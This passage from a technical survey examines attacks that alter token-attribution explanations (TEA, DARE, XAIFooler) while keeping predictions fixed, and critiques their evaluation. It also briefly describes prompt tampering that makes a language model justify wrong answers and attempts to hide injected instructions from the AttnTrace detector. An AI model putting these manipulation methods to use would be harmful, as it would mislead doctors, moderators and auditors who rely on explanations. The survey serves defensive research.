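$$\frac{100 \cdot 0.15}{100 \cdot 0.05} = 3$$

queries. In the experiments TEA hid up to 15% of the words at once, because DistilBERT had learned from texts with about that share hidden. That means one query at a cap of 15%, and three instead of 40 at the highest cap, 40%.

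The drawback is that DistilBERT has less context to work from. With "press" and "delete" both hidden, only "the" and "key" remain, and DistilBERT could just as well produce "turn the ignition key". The attack hides the words that the explanation depends on most, and these often carry much of the meaning. Ivankay and colleagues compared running times with and without this shortcut, but apparently not the quality of the replacements.

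Replacing TEF's synonym list with the full BERT model roughly doubled the running time. Switching to DistilBERT then cut it by 25–35%, and hiding several words at once brought it close to TEF's. A dozen fewer queries to the language model make a difference, even though the attack needs about 325 explanations for a 100-word text (100 for the ranking and 225 for the candidates), because some of the classifiers are tiny. The convolutional network for news items has about 68,000 parameters, compared with 109 million for BERT, so a single query to the language model can take longer than many explanations.

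### How much TEA improves on TEF

Ivankay and colleagues ran both attacks on the five datasets from their earlier paper, with 16 combinations of classifier and explanation method. They plotted the robustness constant $k$ against the share of replaced words and compared the areas under the curves. For most combinations, TEA's area was 30% to 50% larger than TEF's when they measured text distance with a sentence encoder, and 50% to 150% larger when they used perplexity.

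The larger gain with perplexity is unsurprising, because TEA takes its replacements from words to which another language model assigned a high probability. The result confirms that TEA's texts are more fluent, but it doesn't show whether they preserve the meaning.

As with the two Intel edits, $k$ can rise simply because the edited text scores as more similar to the original. In all three of the paper's example pairs, this effect is larger than that of the change in the highlights:

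| Original text | Attribution distance, TEA / TEF | Text distance, TEF / TEA | Resulting rise in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" | 2.6 times | 10 times | 26 times |
| "ben vs. the streak" | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 4.2 times |
| Intel news item | 1.0 times | 4.5 times | 4.6 times |

These are hand-picked examples, and the average rise is far smaller. TEA also lowered the correlation between attributions on average. Still, much of the case for TEA depends on sentence encoders scoring its edits as closer in meaning.

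Ivankay and colleagues found that allowing more than 15 candidates per word did not tend to raise $k$ but took much longer. A longer list cannot reduce the largest change in attribution that a search finds at a given word, but $k$ also depends on how similar the texts are, and a language model's lower-ranked candidates probably fit less well.

### Matching the language model to the medical field

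DistilBERT's vocabulary is a poor match for medical writing. DomainAdaptiveAREstimator (DARE), from the medical paper by Ivankay and colleagues, therefore uses a different language model for each kind of text. They tested it on three datasets:

- **Drug reviews:** 215,063 reviews by patients, mostly in everyday language, with a rating to predict.
- **Cancer abstracts:** 1,852 research abstracts, each with any number of ten labels for the biological "hallmarks" of cancer.
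- **Discharge summaries:** about 60,000 hospital records averaging 2,500 words, labelled with the 50 most common diagnosis codes.

To choose a language model, they hid each word in turn and counted how often the original word was among the model's five best guesses. The main results of this test, known as top-5 accuracy, were:

| Language model | Cancer abstracts | Drug reviews | Discharge summaries |
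|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6% | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| DistilBERT | 73.3% | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 76.8% | **74.5%** | 60.4% |
| PubMedBERT | **90.8%** | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 77.5% | 62.9% | 84.7% |
| Clinical-Longformer | – | – | **86.7%** |

DARE uses the best model in each column. For the drug reviews this is a general model, which makes sense because patients don't write like researchers. The figure for the discharge summaries may overstate how well Clinical-Longformer does, since it was trained on the same collection of records.

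Top-5 accuracy shows how well a model has learned the vocabulary and style of a field. It counts only whether the original word is among the model's five guesses, so it doesn't show whether the other guesses are good replacements. After "the patient has no history of", for example, a good medical model might well predict several different diseases. DARE takes just five candidates per word for the abstracts. In about 91% of cases one of these would be the original word, leaving at most four real alternatives, whose quality the test doesn't measure.

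DARE also ranks the words differently. Blanking out each word of a discharge summary would take about 2,500 explanations, so DARE uses a gradient:

$$I = \nabla_{s}\, d\big[A(s + \epsilon),\, A(s)\big]$$

$\epsilon$ is presumably a small shift in the word vectors. Without it, the distance $d$ would be at its minimum of zero, so the gradient would be zero for every word. With it, one calculation estimates how strongly the explanation responds to each word. The estimate holds only for very small changes to the vectors, and replacing a word makes a larger change, so the ranking may be less accurate than TEA's. A poor ranking could matter because DARE replaces few words, at most 5% in the reviews and abstracts and 0.5% in the discharge summaries.

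Because DARE uses the gradient, it also needs access to the model's internals, unlike TEF and TEA. Developers testing their own classifier have this access, but an outside attacker usually would not.

Ivankay and colleagues say DARE chooses the candidate with the highest ratio of attribution change to text change, but in their pseudocode it compares only the attribution change, as TEA does. If the program follows the pseudocode, DARE's medical similarity score does not affect which edits it chooses. The pseudocode does correct the formula for the share of replaced words, which was wrong in TEF and TEA.

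### Texts with several labels

An abstract can have several labels at once, and each label has its own attribution. DARE requires the whole set $L$ of predicted labels to stay the same and adds up the attributions:

$$A(s) = \sum_{l \in L} A(s, l)$$

With up to 50 diagnosis codes, keeping every label is a strict condition, because an edit fails if even one code appears or disappears.

Adding a word's attributions across diagnoses can hide changes. Suppose a word scores 0.5 for one diagnosis and −0.5 for another, so its total is zero. If an edit reverses both scores, the total stays zero, even though a doctor looking at either diagnosis separately would see the word change colour. An attack that compared the attributions separately for each diagnosis would register this change and might show explanations to be less robust than DARE does.

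### Why a plausible false explanation is more dangerous

The argument behind DARE starts from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation that misrepresents the model does limited harm if it also looks absurd, because an expert will probably reject it. An equally false explanation that matches the expert's expectations is harder to detect. Ivankay and colleagues call such explanations "convincing lies", an idea they take from Rizzo and colleagues. They worry that a doctor might disregard important words in a patient's record because an otherwise sensible explanation gives them no weight.

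This argument is persuasive, but DARE doesn't measure the danger it describes. It tests how similar the edited text is to the original and how far the attribution has moved, but not whether a doctor would find the new attribution convincing. The paper moves from plausible explanations to plausible edits, but a plausible edit can still have an implausible explanation. "Hit the delete key" is a natural sentence whether or not its highlights make sense.

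Seeking the largest possible change in an explanation may make it less plausible. If the original highlights fell on the right symptoms, the edit that changes them most will tend to move them to irrelevant words or reverse their colours, and an expert could notice that. An attacker who wanted to mislead convincingly would instead aim for a particular false explanation, perhaps one that drops a single symptom and leaves the rest alone. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of this general kind for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The attack steers CLIP's explanation maps in a chosen way and preserves its predictions.

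*When AI Persuades* (2026) considers a more direct threat, in which the attacker controls the explanation itself. The attacker gets a language model to write a persuasive justification for a wrong answer, for example by tampering with its prompt, so that the user will accept the answer. This attack fits the idea of a convincing lie better than DARE does, but it requires much more control than replacing a few words.

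### Published edits that change the meaning

An edit that changes what the text means is weak evidence that an explanation is fragile, even if the edit sounds natural. This problem also occurs without language models, since TEF's synonym vectors produced the change from "rumsfeld" to "clinton" in the previous section. But language models make it easier to miss, because a changed word stands out less in a fluent sentence.

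In one example, TEA replaces "streak" with "steelers" in a headline. In the original, "ben" is Ben Roethlisberger, the Pittsburgh Steelers' quarterback, and the streak belongs to the Patriots. The edited headline has him playing against his own team, yet the reported similarity is 0.97.

DARE's change from "happier" to "anything" is less serious. A patient taking the antidepressant Zoloft wrote "i didn't feel much better or happier", which the edit changes to "i didn't feel much better or anything". The new sentence is good informal English and still reports little benefit, but it no longer mentions happiness. The similarity score is 0.99, and the cosine between the two attributions is −0.32.

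Other edited drug reviews in the same paper reverse what the patient wrote:

| Original | Edited | Similarity of the whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| "other ssri's have either: made me more anxious" | "My ssri's have never made me more anxious" | 0.97 |
| "another failed med" | "another new med" | 1.0 |
| "another failed med" | "another miracle med" | 1.0 |
| "i so far do really like this birth control" | "lol so NOT do i like this under control" | 0.91 |

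The edited drug reviews had an average similarity of about 0.92. Three of these four edits score higher, so a filter with that average as its minimum would accept them.

The last edit also casts doubt on the prediction. The classifier rated the original review 8 out of 10, and it gave the same rating, with a reported confidence of 1.0, after the edit made the patient's opinion of the drug negative. The search counts this edit as valid because the predicted class is unchanged. But a reader might reasonably expect the rating to fall, in which case the main problem is with the classifier. This does not settle whether a change of meaning would also justify the change in the highlights.

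### Why sentence encoders accept these edits

Changing one word in a hundred usually moves the sentence vector very little, because the other 99 words still contribute as before. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders have not learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Chiang and Lee tested this kind of similarity filter on news items that TextFooler had attacked. At the positions TextFooler had changed, they substituted between one and ten words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words, and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, it stayed above roughly 0.80. Prediction attacks often set their minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower, so the filter lets many bad replacements through. These results come from comparing a short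 stretch of text around each change. Similarities were even higher when Chiang and Lee compared whole texts, as TEA does, and other encoders behaved in much the same way.

The encoders matter all the more because language models suggest so few real synonyms. Chiang and Lee took 30 candidates for each word TextFooler had replaced and sorted them with WordNet. On average, the 30 candidates contained:

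| Source of candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When the word was hidden, as it is in TEA, BERT produced fewer than one correct synonym for every ten words. Hiding the word removes the best evidence of its meaning, so BERT predicts any word that fits the context. Leaving the word visible nearly doubled the number of correct synonyms, but the number was still very small.

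Chiang and Lee regard being a synonym in WordNet as a minimum requirement, which is probably too strict, because a replacement can preserve the meaning of a particular sentence without being a listed synonym. They did not ask people to judge the "other words", although they found most of the examples they printed unrelated to the originals. TEA and DARE also use shorter lists, and a model's first few candidates may be better than its thirtieth. Even so, most of TEA's candidates probably do not preserve the meaning.

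Synonym vectors have the opposite strengths. In another of Chiang and Lee's tests, these vectors scored 0.98 out of 1 at separating correct synonyms from antonyms but only 0.63 at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, returns to synonym vectors because words chosen only for their context can differ in meaning from the words they replace.

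Using both methods together seems more sensible. A candidate would have to fit the context and have a word vector close to the original's. The first condition would probably exclude "newspaper the delete key", and the second would probably exclude "ben vs. the steelers". BERT suggests so few synonyms that many words would have no candidates left, which would weaken the attack. But a smaller change in the highlights after replacing words with real synonyms would be more informative than a larger one after replacing "failed" with "miracle".

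The grammar error counts for TEA may also be too low. Ivankay and colleagues used LanguageTool to show that TEA's edits add fewer errors than TEF's. But when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per item.

### Human judgements of edited texts

Neither TEA's paper nor DARE's reports human ratings of whether the edits preserve meaning, so the best available evidence comes from attacks on predictions, and it is mostly unfavourable. Chiang and Lee cite ratings by Hauser and colleagues in which people judged that three well-known attacks failed to preserve meaning. Two of the three, BERT-Attack and BAE, take their replacements from a masked language model. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly found that readers often could not recover the original label after such attacks.

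Morris and colleagues tested how much two synonym attacks depended on bad edits. They found that the attacks introduced grammatical errors in 38% of the edited texts. When they tightened the limits on similarity and grammar to match human judgements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) has a more favourable result. For 100 successful attacks, annotators judged whether the review was positive or negative before and after a synonym replacement. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of texts that the search had already altered. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires the meaning to stay the same, since "sexual dysfunction" and "nerve dysfunction" differ in meaning but are equally negative. The drop from 85% to 71% suggests that changes in meaning accumulate as an attack makes more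 edits.

Stricter limits would probably weaken explanation attacks less than prediction attacks, since even random synonyms changed the highlights considerably in the earlier experiments. But those synonyms were often poor too. A convincing test would have people pick out the edits that preserve meaning, then measure how much the highlights change for those edits alone.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

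Newer attacks make more use of language models, but most don't target explanations. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ways of attacking search systems, reward models and chatbots. Replacements guided by a masked language model produced much more readable texts than those guided by gradients, and the attacks still succeeded. *Adversarial Lens* (2025) takes replacement words from the intermediate layers of a large language model to mislead models that evaluate text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), large language models write the misleading text themselves to change predictions.

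No published attack appears to use a large language model to write edits that move token highlights. Such an attack would be easy to build with a program that requests many paraphrases, discards those that change the predicted class, and keeps the one whose highlights moved furthest. Current language models would also be far better than a sentence encoder at detecting that "failed" and "miracle" are not interchangeable. The main difficulty would be comparing the explanations, because a free paraphrase changes the number and order of the words, so its scores can't be matched to the original's by position. Limiting the model to replacing single words with single words would avoid this.

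For models that write text, the nearest work concerns other kinds of explanation. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights to find which passages in a long prompt led to an answer, such as instructions hidden by an attacker. It also tests malicious passages written to control the answer while receiving little attention, and reports that it was hard to push the attention low enough to escape detection. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that other attackers would fail, because the method's own developers ran the test.

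Sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activations into concepts that people can name, look more vulnerable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny edits to the input could change the reported concepts in most of their scenarios without notably affecting the model's activations. When the activations barely change, it is hard to defend a different reading of them as faithful. Attacks on token highlights would be stronger evidence if they also checked how much the model's activations changed.

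## Attacks on LIME explanations

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same unedited text can rank the words differently. An attacker can attribute any change in Integrated Gradients scores to the edit, but a change in LIME scores has to be larger than a second run would produce. This comparison is central to Burger and colleagues' 2023 paper, which first measures how much LIME varies by itself and then tests whether their attack, XAIFooler, can change the explanations more.

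### How much LIME varies without an attack

By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies of a text with words removed. For each copy, it draws a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, then deletes every occurrence of that many distinct words. On average, this removes about half the words. LIME gives less weight to copies with more words missing, but this only partly corrects for the deletions, since at the default setting a copy missing half its words still has half the weight of the full text.

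Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that the scores settle down as the number of copies $n$ grows. They approach a fixed list $\beta$, which depends only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. If an edit changes this list to $\beta'$, the difference between the two explanations that a user sees is

$$\hat{\beta}' - \hat{\beta} = (\beta' - \beta) + (e' - e)$$

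where $e$ and $e'$ are the sampling errors of the two runs. Only the first bracket is an effect of the edit. The errors shrink roughly with the square root of $n$, so halving them takes four times as many copies.

Long texts need more copies. For a text with $d$ distinct words and a classifier whose output never exceeds $M$, the proof guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \eta$ once $n$ is of the order of

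$$\max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\} \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as it loses words. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the first term in the braces by 512. But the bound is far too pessimistic for planning. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ alone is more than $10^{69}$. Yet Mardaoui and Garreau found that 100 runs with 5,000 copies each agreed well with their predictions for simple classifiers and reviews of about 30 distinct words.

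Burger and colleagues measured the variation for real classifiers. They explained each text with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies and compared the results with the explanation from 5,000 copies:

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| Tweets | 11 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |

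Explanations for the film reviews were the least stable, as the theory suggests. LIME has to score many more words from the same number of copies, and most of those words have little effect, so their scores are close together and their ranking changes easily. Length can't fully explain the differences, because explanations for the tweets were slightly less stable than those for the longer descriptions of symptoms.

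The averages in this baseline probably overstate how much two LIME runs with the same large number of copies would differ, because an explanation from 1,000 copies has more sampling error than one from 5,000. Repeating LIME several times at the attack's exact setting would give a better baseline.

The results also cast doubt on ExplainFooler's figures for LIME, because Sinha and colleagues used only 500 copies per explanation. Sampling error should be about three times as large with 500 copies as with 5,000. For film reviews, Burger and colleagues found that with fewer than about 4,000 copies, even small changes in the number produced quite different explanations. They conclude that ExplainFooler significantly overestimated LIME's instability. They seem to be right about the size of the reported drops, but the noise matters less for the comparison with random swaps, since it affected both.

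### How XAIFooler chooses its edits

XAIFooler looks for the edited text $\tilde{s}$ whose explanation is least similar to the original one:

$$\min_{\tilde{s}} \; \text{RBO}\big[A(s), A(\tilde{s})\big]$$

The predicted class must stay the same, the two texts must be similar enough in meaning, and the number of replaced words may not exceed a set share of the text. The words at the top of the original explanation must also appear in the new one. The search runs as follows:

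1. Explain the original text with LIME, and set aside stop words and the $k$ words with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
2. Delete each remaining word in turn and order the words by how much the prediction changes, with the largest change first.
3. For the first word on this list, collect replacements that have the same part of speech and a nearby vector in the counter-fitted word space that TextFooler also uses.
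4. Discard any replacement that breaks one of the limits, run LIME on the others, and keep the one that lowers RBO most. If none lowers it, leave the word alone.
5. Go on to the next word until the text reaches the cap on edits or no words are left.

The paper's main text caps replacements at 10% of the words, but its appendix gives the cap as 20%. For a film review of average length, those caps allow 23 and 46 replacements, respectively.

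Apart from the protection of the top words, this is close to the earlier synonym attacks. That protection matters a great deal when the explanation is a list of words. Suppose an attack replaces the top-ranked word with a perfect synonym, and LIME gives the synonym the same score and the same first place. A strict comparison counts the old word as missing at every depth, so for a long list

$$\text{RBO} = 1 - \frac{1-p}{p} \ln \frac{1}{1-p}$$

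With Burger and colleagues' settings, this is 0.54 for film reviews and 0.30 for symptoms. The attack would look highly successful even though no highlight had moved. If the top words must stay in the text, an attack can succeed only by changing how LIME ranks the words that remain. Giving credit for synonyms, as the weighted measures described earlier do, also removes most of this error. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) reports that the same attacks on LIME looked weaker with this credit, whichever of three methods rated the synonyms.

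There is another reason, unrelated to the measure, not to replace the word that the prediction most depends on. Stability means that small changes to a text should have small effects on its explanation, and replacing that word is not a small change. A real attacker could still replace it, so XAIFooler is weaker in this respect than the attacks it is meant to represent.

Like LIME, XAIFooler only needs to submit texts and read the classifier's output. An attacker with this access can run LIME privately, even if the service never shows its highlights to outsiders. But the service will explain the edited text using its own randomly altered copies, and perhaps different settings. An edit that changed the attacker's LIME explanation only slightly more than random variation would may therefore have no visible effect on the service's explanation.

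### Results on three kinds of text

Burger and colleagues tested XAIFooler on film reviews, symptom descriptions with 21 possible diagnoses, and tweets from a gender bias dataset. For each dataset they trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0.89 and 0.97. They used 4,500 copies per explanation for the reviews, 2,500 for the symptoms and 1,500 for the tweets, because more copies added little stability.

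The evaluation of XAIFooler used four baselines. One was LIME's own variation on unedited texts. Another replaced random words with random neighbours. The other two ran the same search as XAIFooler but used the location of mass or the L2 distance in place of RBO.

On average, XAIFooler increased the change in the words' ranks by 128% and reduced the top-$k$ intersection by 14.63% compared with the baselines. The second figure is closer to what a reader would notice. For BERT on film reviews, the intersection was 0.83 from LIME's own variation and 0.72 after the attack, so two five-word explanations share 3.6 words on average instead of about 4.2. The two measures differ so much because rank change depends on how far each word moves. A word that falls from third place to eleventh adds more than twice as much to the rank change as one that falls from third to sixth, although both leave the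 top five.

Even the modest drop may include some noise, because XAIFooler runs LIME on many edited texts and keeps the ones with the lowest similarity. Some of these will be low partly because of the random copies LIME happened to draw. If the edits had no effect and the similarity varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 100 results would still be about 0.13 below the average. The baseline for LIME's own variation is an average over runs, so it contains no such selection. A fairer test would explain the final text again with fresh copies, preferably several times.

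Burger and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed target, in which an attack succeeded only if RBO fell to 0.5. Unedited texts scored about 0.8 on average, so this left a good margin for noise. The results were:

| Classifier | Texts | Success rate | Average time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | Film reviews | 37% | 14 minutes |
| BERT | Film reviews | 56% | 2 hours |
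| Simple feedforward network | Hate-speech dataset | 6% | 32 seconds |
| RoBERTa | Hate-speech dataset | 3% | 11 minutes |

The attack worked much better on film reviews than on short posts. The posts averaged 14 tokens, and some had no words left to replace after the search excluded stop words and top-ranked words. Many of the failures therefore reflect a lack of replaceable words and are not evidence that LIME's explanations were stable.

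The 56% figure for BERT is probably too high. To save time, the experiment used 2,500 copies per explanation for BERT, which is half the default and well within the range where LIME's explanations of film reviews are unstable. The BERT test also covered only 50 reviews.

Computing time limits all of this research. With the default 5,000 copies per explanation, no attack on the BERT film-review classifier finished within six hours. The search can require hundreds of explanations for a single text, and 200 explanations with 4,500 copies each require 900,000 runs of the classifier. In the main experiment, XAIFooler needed about nine and a half minutes per film review with RoBERTa on one graphics card. That is feasible for someone disguising a single document, but the number of queries would be conspicuous if they all had to go to someone else's service.

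### What a doctor or a moderator would see

In the peptic ulcer example, two edits moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in LIME's list. Both replacements are good synonyms and neither alters a symptom, so the usual objection that the edit changed the meaning hardly applies.

A better objection is that some of the change may be sampling noise. If "joint" were the only word to fall and the words below it each moved up one place, RBO would drop by only about 0.07 at the setting for symptoms. LIME's explanations of these texts already differed by 16% on average when only the number of copies changed. Other words probably moved too, but we can't tell from a single pair of explanations how much of the change came from the edit. The distinction may not matter much to the doctor, because if sampling alone can push a symptom out of the top ten, the list is unreliable even when nobody has tampered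 with the text.

Burger and colleagues applied XAIFooler to 300 hate-speech posts and found that it could lower the rank of offensive words in LIME's explanations. A content moderator who saw only the top few words might then see harmless ones and miss the offensive word.

But the attack doesn't remove the top-ranked words from the text, so a moderator who reads the post will still see the offensive word. The risk is greater when people work from the list alone, for example when an auditor reviews the reasons for thousands of removals or when a platform sends its users an automatic explanation. It is also greater for coded language, because a moderator may need the highlights to notice the offensive word.

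### Edits of a single word

One way to separate the effect of an edit from noise is to find the fewest edits that change the explanation. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* replaces the greedy search with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of ten edited texts, discards the worse half, and makes new ones by joining the beginning of one text to the end of another and replacing further words. It repeats this for up to ten generations, which takes about three and a half times as long as the greedy search.

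On descriptions of symptoms, the genetic search reduced RBO (with $p = 0.5$) to 30% for 45% of the texts, compared with 9% for the greedy search. On tweets the difference was smaller, at 24% compared with 15%. Each group had only about 20 texts, so one text changes these rates by roughly five percentage points, and the difference on tweets is weak evidence. The genetic search did not reliably need fewer edits. Both methods replaced a similar share of words on average, although for some measures the genetic search's best case was much better, such as three edits instead of seven.

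The more convincing examples change just one word. In a patient's description that begins "I've been feeling really sick", changing "really" to "truly" lowered RBO to 0.49. In a tweet, the greedy search lowered RBO to 0.42 by changing "good job" to "nice job". Both scores mean that LIME's top word was no longer ranked first.

Such results are common among the attacks that succeed. In their 2024 comparison of similarity measures, Burger and colleagues found that successful attacks at this setting and a 50% threshold replaced an average of 7% of the words in tweets and 5% in symptom descriptions, or roughly one word per text. Most attacks failed no matter how many of the permitted words they replaced. This suggests that the texts fall into two groups. In some, the top two words have nearly equal scores, and almost any change, even just running LIME again, can reverse their order. In others,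 one word scores well above the rest, like "headaches" in the earlier medical example, which stayed in first place even after seven replacements.

Near ties don't explain every case. In one tweet that Burger and colleagues attacked in 2024, the writer loves dogs but wishes their own would help by fetching balls "while i play tennis". LIME ranked "dogs" first (2.60), "balls" second (2.10) and "tennis" seventh (0.04). Replacing "play" with "toy" raised "tennis" to first, with a score of 3.04. The scores for "dogs" and "balls" barely changed, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. Three further replacements only lowered RBO from 0.289 to 0.265. Replacing "play" clearly altered how the classifier used "tennis", but "toy tennis" is not a reasonable paraphrase of "play tennis", so it is less clear that the explanation should have stayed the same.

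### Making LIME steadier

The simplest remedy is to use more copies, which takes longer but needs no new method. Some stabilised versions of LIME keep sampling until the ranking stops changing. Others replace the random copies with a fixed set. Fixing the random seed also makes repeated runs identical, but it only hides the sampling error, because the user gets the same inaccurate scores every time.

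Sampling noise is avoidable for very short texts. A tweet with 11 distinct words has only 2,047 possible thinned copies, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME makes by default. A program could run the classifier once on each, weight each result by how often LIME would draw that copy, and compute $\beta$ without sampling error. Any change in $\beta$ after an edit would then come from the edit. This quickly becomes impractical for longer texts, since one with 29 distinct words has more than 500 million copies.

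Removing the sampling error doesn't protect LIME against an attack that changes $\beta$ itself. It also doesn't determine which $\beta$ is correct, because $\beta$ depends on the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau show a review in which the word "came" counts against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Two users who choose different bandwidths could therefore get explanations that give the same word opposite signs, even with no sampling error.

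There is some evidence that the scores LIME converges to can be faithful. Mardaoui and Garreau examined classifiers simple enough for LIME's scores to be checked by hand. One returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words high scores and all other words scores near zero. For a classifier that adds up weighted word frequencies, LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to that word's contribution. These results don't extend to BERT, where the effect of a word can depend on all the others.

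LIME's linear model can also fail in a more basic way, by predicting a different class from the classifier it is supposed to explain. Burger and colleagues found that this happened for around 5% of the edited film reviews in the fixed-target experiment. Such an explanation is unfaithful even if it is stable, and a program could easily detect the disagreement and warn the user.

### SHAP

When SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word subsets, it has the same problem of random variation as LIME and needs the same kind of baseline. Slack and colleagues' attack on SHAP altered the classifier and used tables of personal data, so it provides little evidence about word edits. XAIFooler could be adapted to attack SHAP with few changes, since Burger and colleagues designed it for any method that returns a ranked list of words. They left the comparison between SHAP and LIME to later work.

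Results for LIME may not apply to SHAP. SHAP gives the most weight to copies of the text that keep nearly all the words or almost none, whereas LIME steadily reduces a copy's weight as more words are removed. An edit that mainly changes the classifier's output on copies missing about half their words could therefore change LIME's attributions a lot and SHAP's much less.

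## Why highlights move when the prediction does not, and whether that makes them wrong

A text's predicted class tells us very little about the model's gradients at that text. If a text has 20 words and each word vector has 300 numbers, the model's input has 6,000 numbers. Keeping the output at exactly the same value puts only one condition on those numbers, and keeping the same class is even less restrictive. Some of the inputs that keep the class probably have gradients very different from the original's, and an explanation attack needs to find only one of them.

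### Sharp bends in the model's output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much freedom this leaves. They took pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and looked for a slightly altered dog picture whose explanation matched the cat's. To find it, they minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

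where $x'$ is the altered picture, $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the target explanation and $g$ is the network's full list of outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second holds the outputs still. The attack worked on six explanation methods with 100 pictures each. The class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001, so a loss of confidence can't account for the result.

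Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient points in the direction that increases the output fastest, at right angles to the surface. If the gradient turns a lot over a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. On a circle of radius $R$, moving a distance $s$ along the circle turns the gradient by $s/R$ radians. A distance of 0.1 turns it by 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by 115 degrees if the radius is 0.05.

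A surface in many dimensions bends by different amounts in different directions. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the sharpest bend, or curvature, in the region, and let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

Here $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between the points, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

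The number $\beta$ measures how sharply the network's activation functions bend. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly suggested that a small step near such a kink can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, rounds off the kink, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler. ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the theorem sets no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation with softplus in place of ReLU and leave the classifier unchanged. Developers can also train a model to have lower curvature.

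### From small steps to word replacements

The experiments used only photographs, and the theorem covers only plain gradients. The theorem also requires both inputs to have the same output, whereas replacing "press" with "hit" usually changes the output slightly. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound adds no information once curvature times distance reaches 2, and replacing one word with another may well push that product above 2.

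A more general relation does carry over. For a smooth model $f$ and a jump $\delta$ of any length,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta \; dt$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. Sharp bends make this difference large, but so can gentle bends over a long distance. On a circle whose radius equals the length of the jump, the gradient still turns by 57 degrees. So highlights in text can move even where the model is fairly smooth, and a remedy has to keep the curvature low all the way from one word to the next, not just close to the original text.

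Gradients have a further weakness that is worse for text than for images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function's values on the surface where real data lie do not constrain its derivatives at right angles to that surface. Real texts are isolated points and don't form a surface, so two classifiers could agree on every possible text and still have different gradients at each one. Gradient methods therefore partly measure how a model treats vectors that correspond to no word. LIME and leave-one-out avoid this problem because they only run the model on sequences of real words, though many of those sequences are unnatural.

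### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a classifier scores each word for negativity, outputs the highest score, and labels the text "Negative" if that score is above 0.5. In "a tedious, dull film", "tedious" scores 1.0, "dull" scores 0.9 and the other words score 0, so the output is 1.0. Replacing "dull" with "boring", which scores 1.1, raises the output to 1.1, but the label is still "Negative".

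In the original text, slightly raising the score of "tedious" would raise the output by the same amount, while slightly raising the score of "dull" would not change it. The gradient is therefore 1 for "tedious" and 0 for "dull". Integrated Gradients scales both scores up from zero together, so "tedious" has the higher score throughout and gets the full attribution of 1.0. After the edit, "boring" has the higher score throughout and gets the full 1.1.

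The Shapley value is a word's average contribution over random orders of arrival, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it, and two words have only two orders. If "tedious" arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.0. If it arrives after "dull", it raises the output from 0.9 to 1.0. Hence

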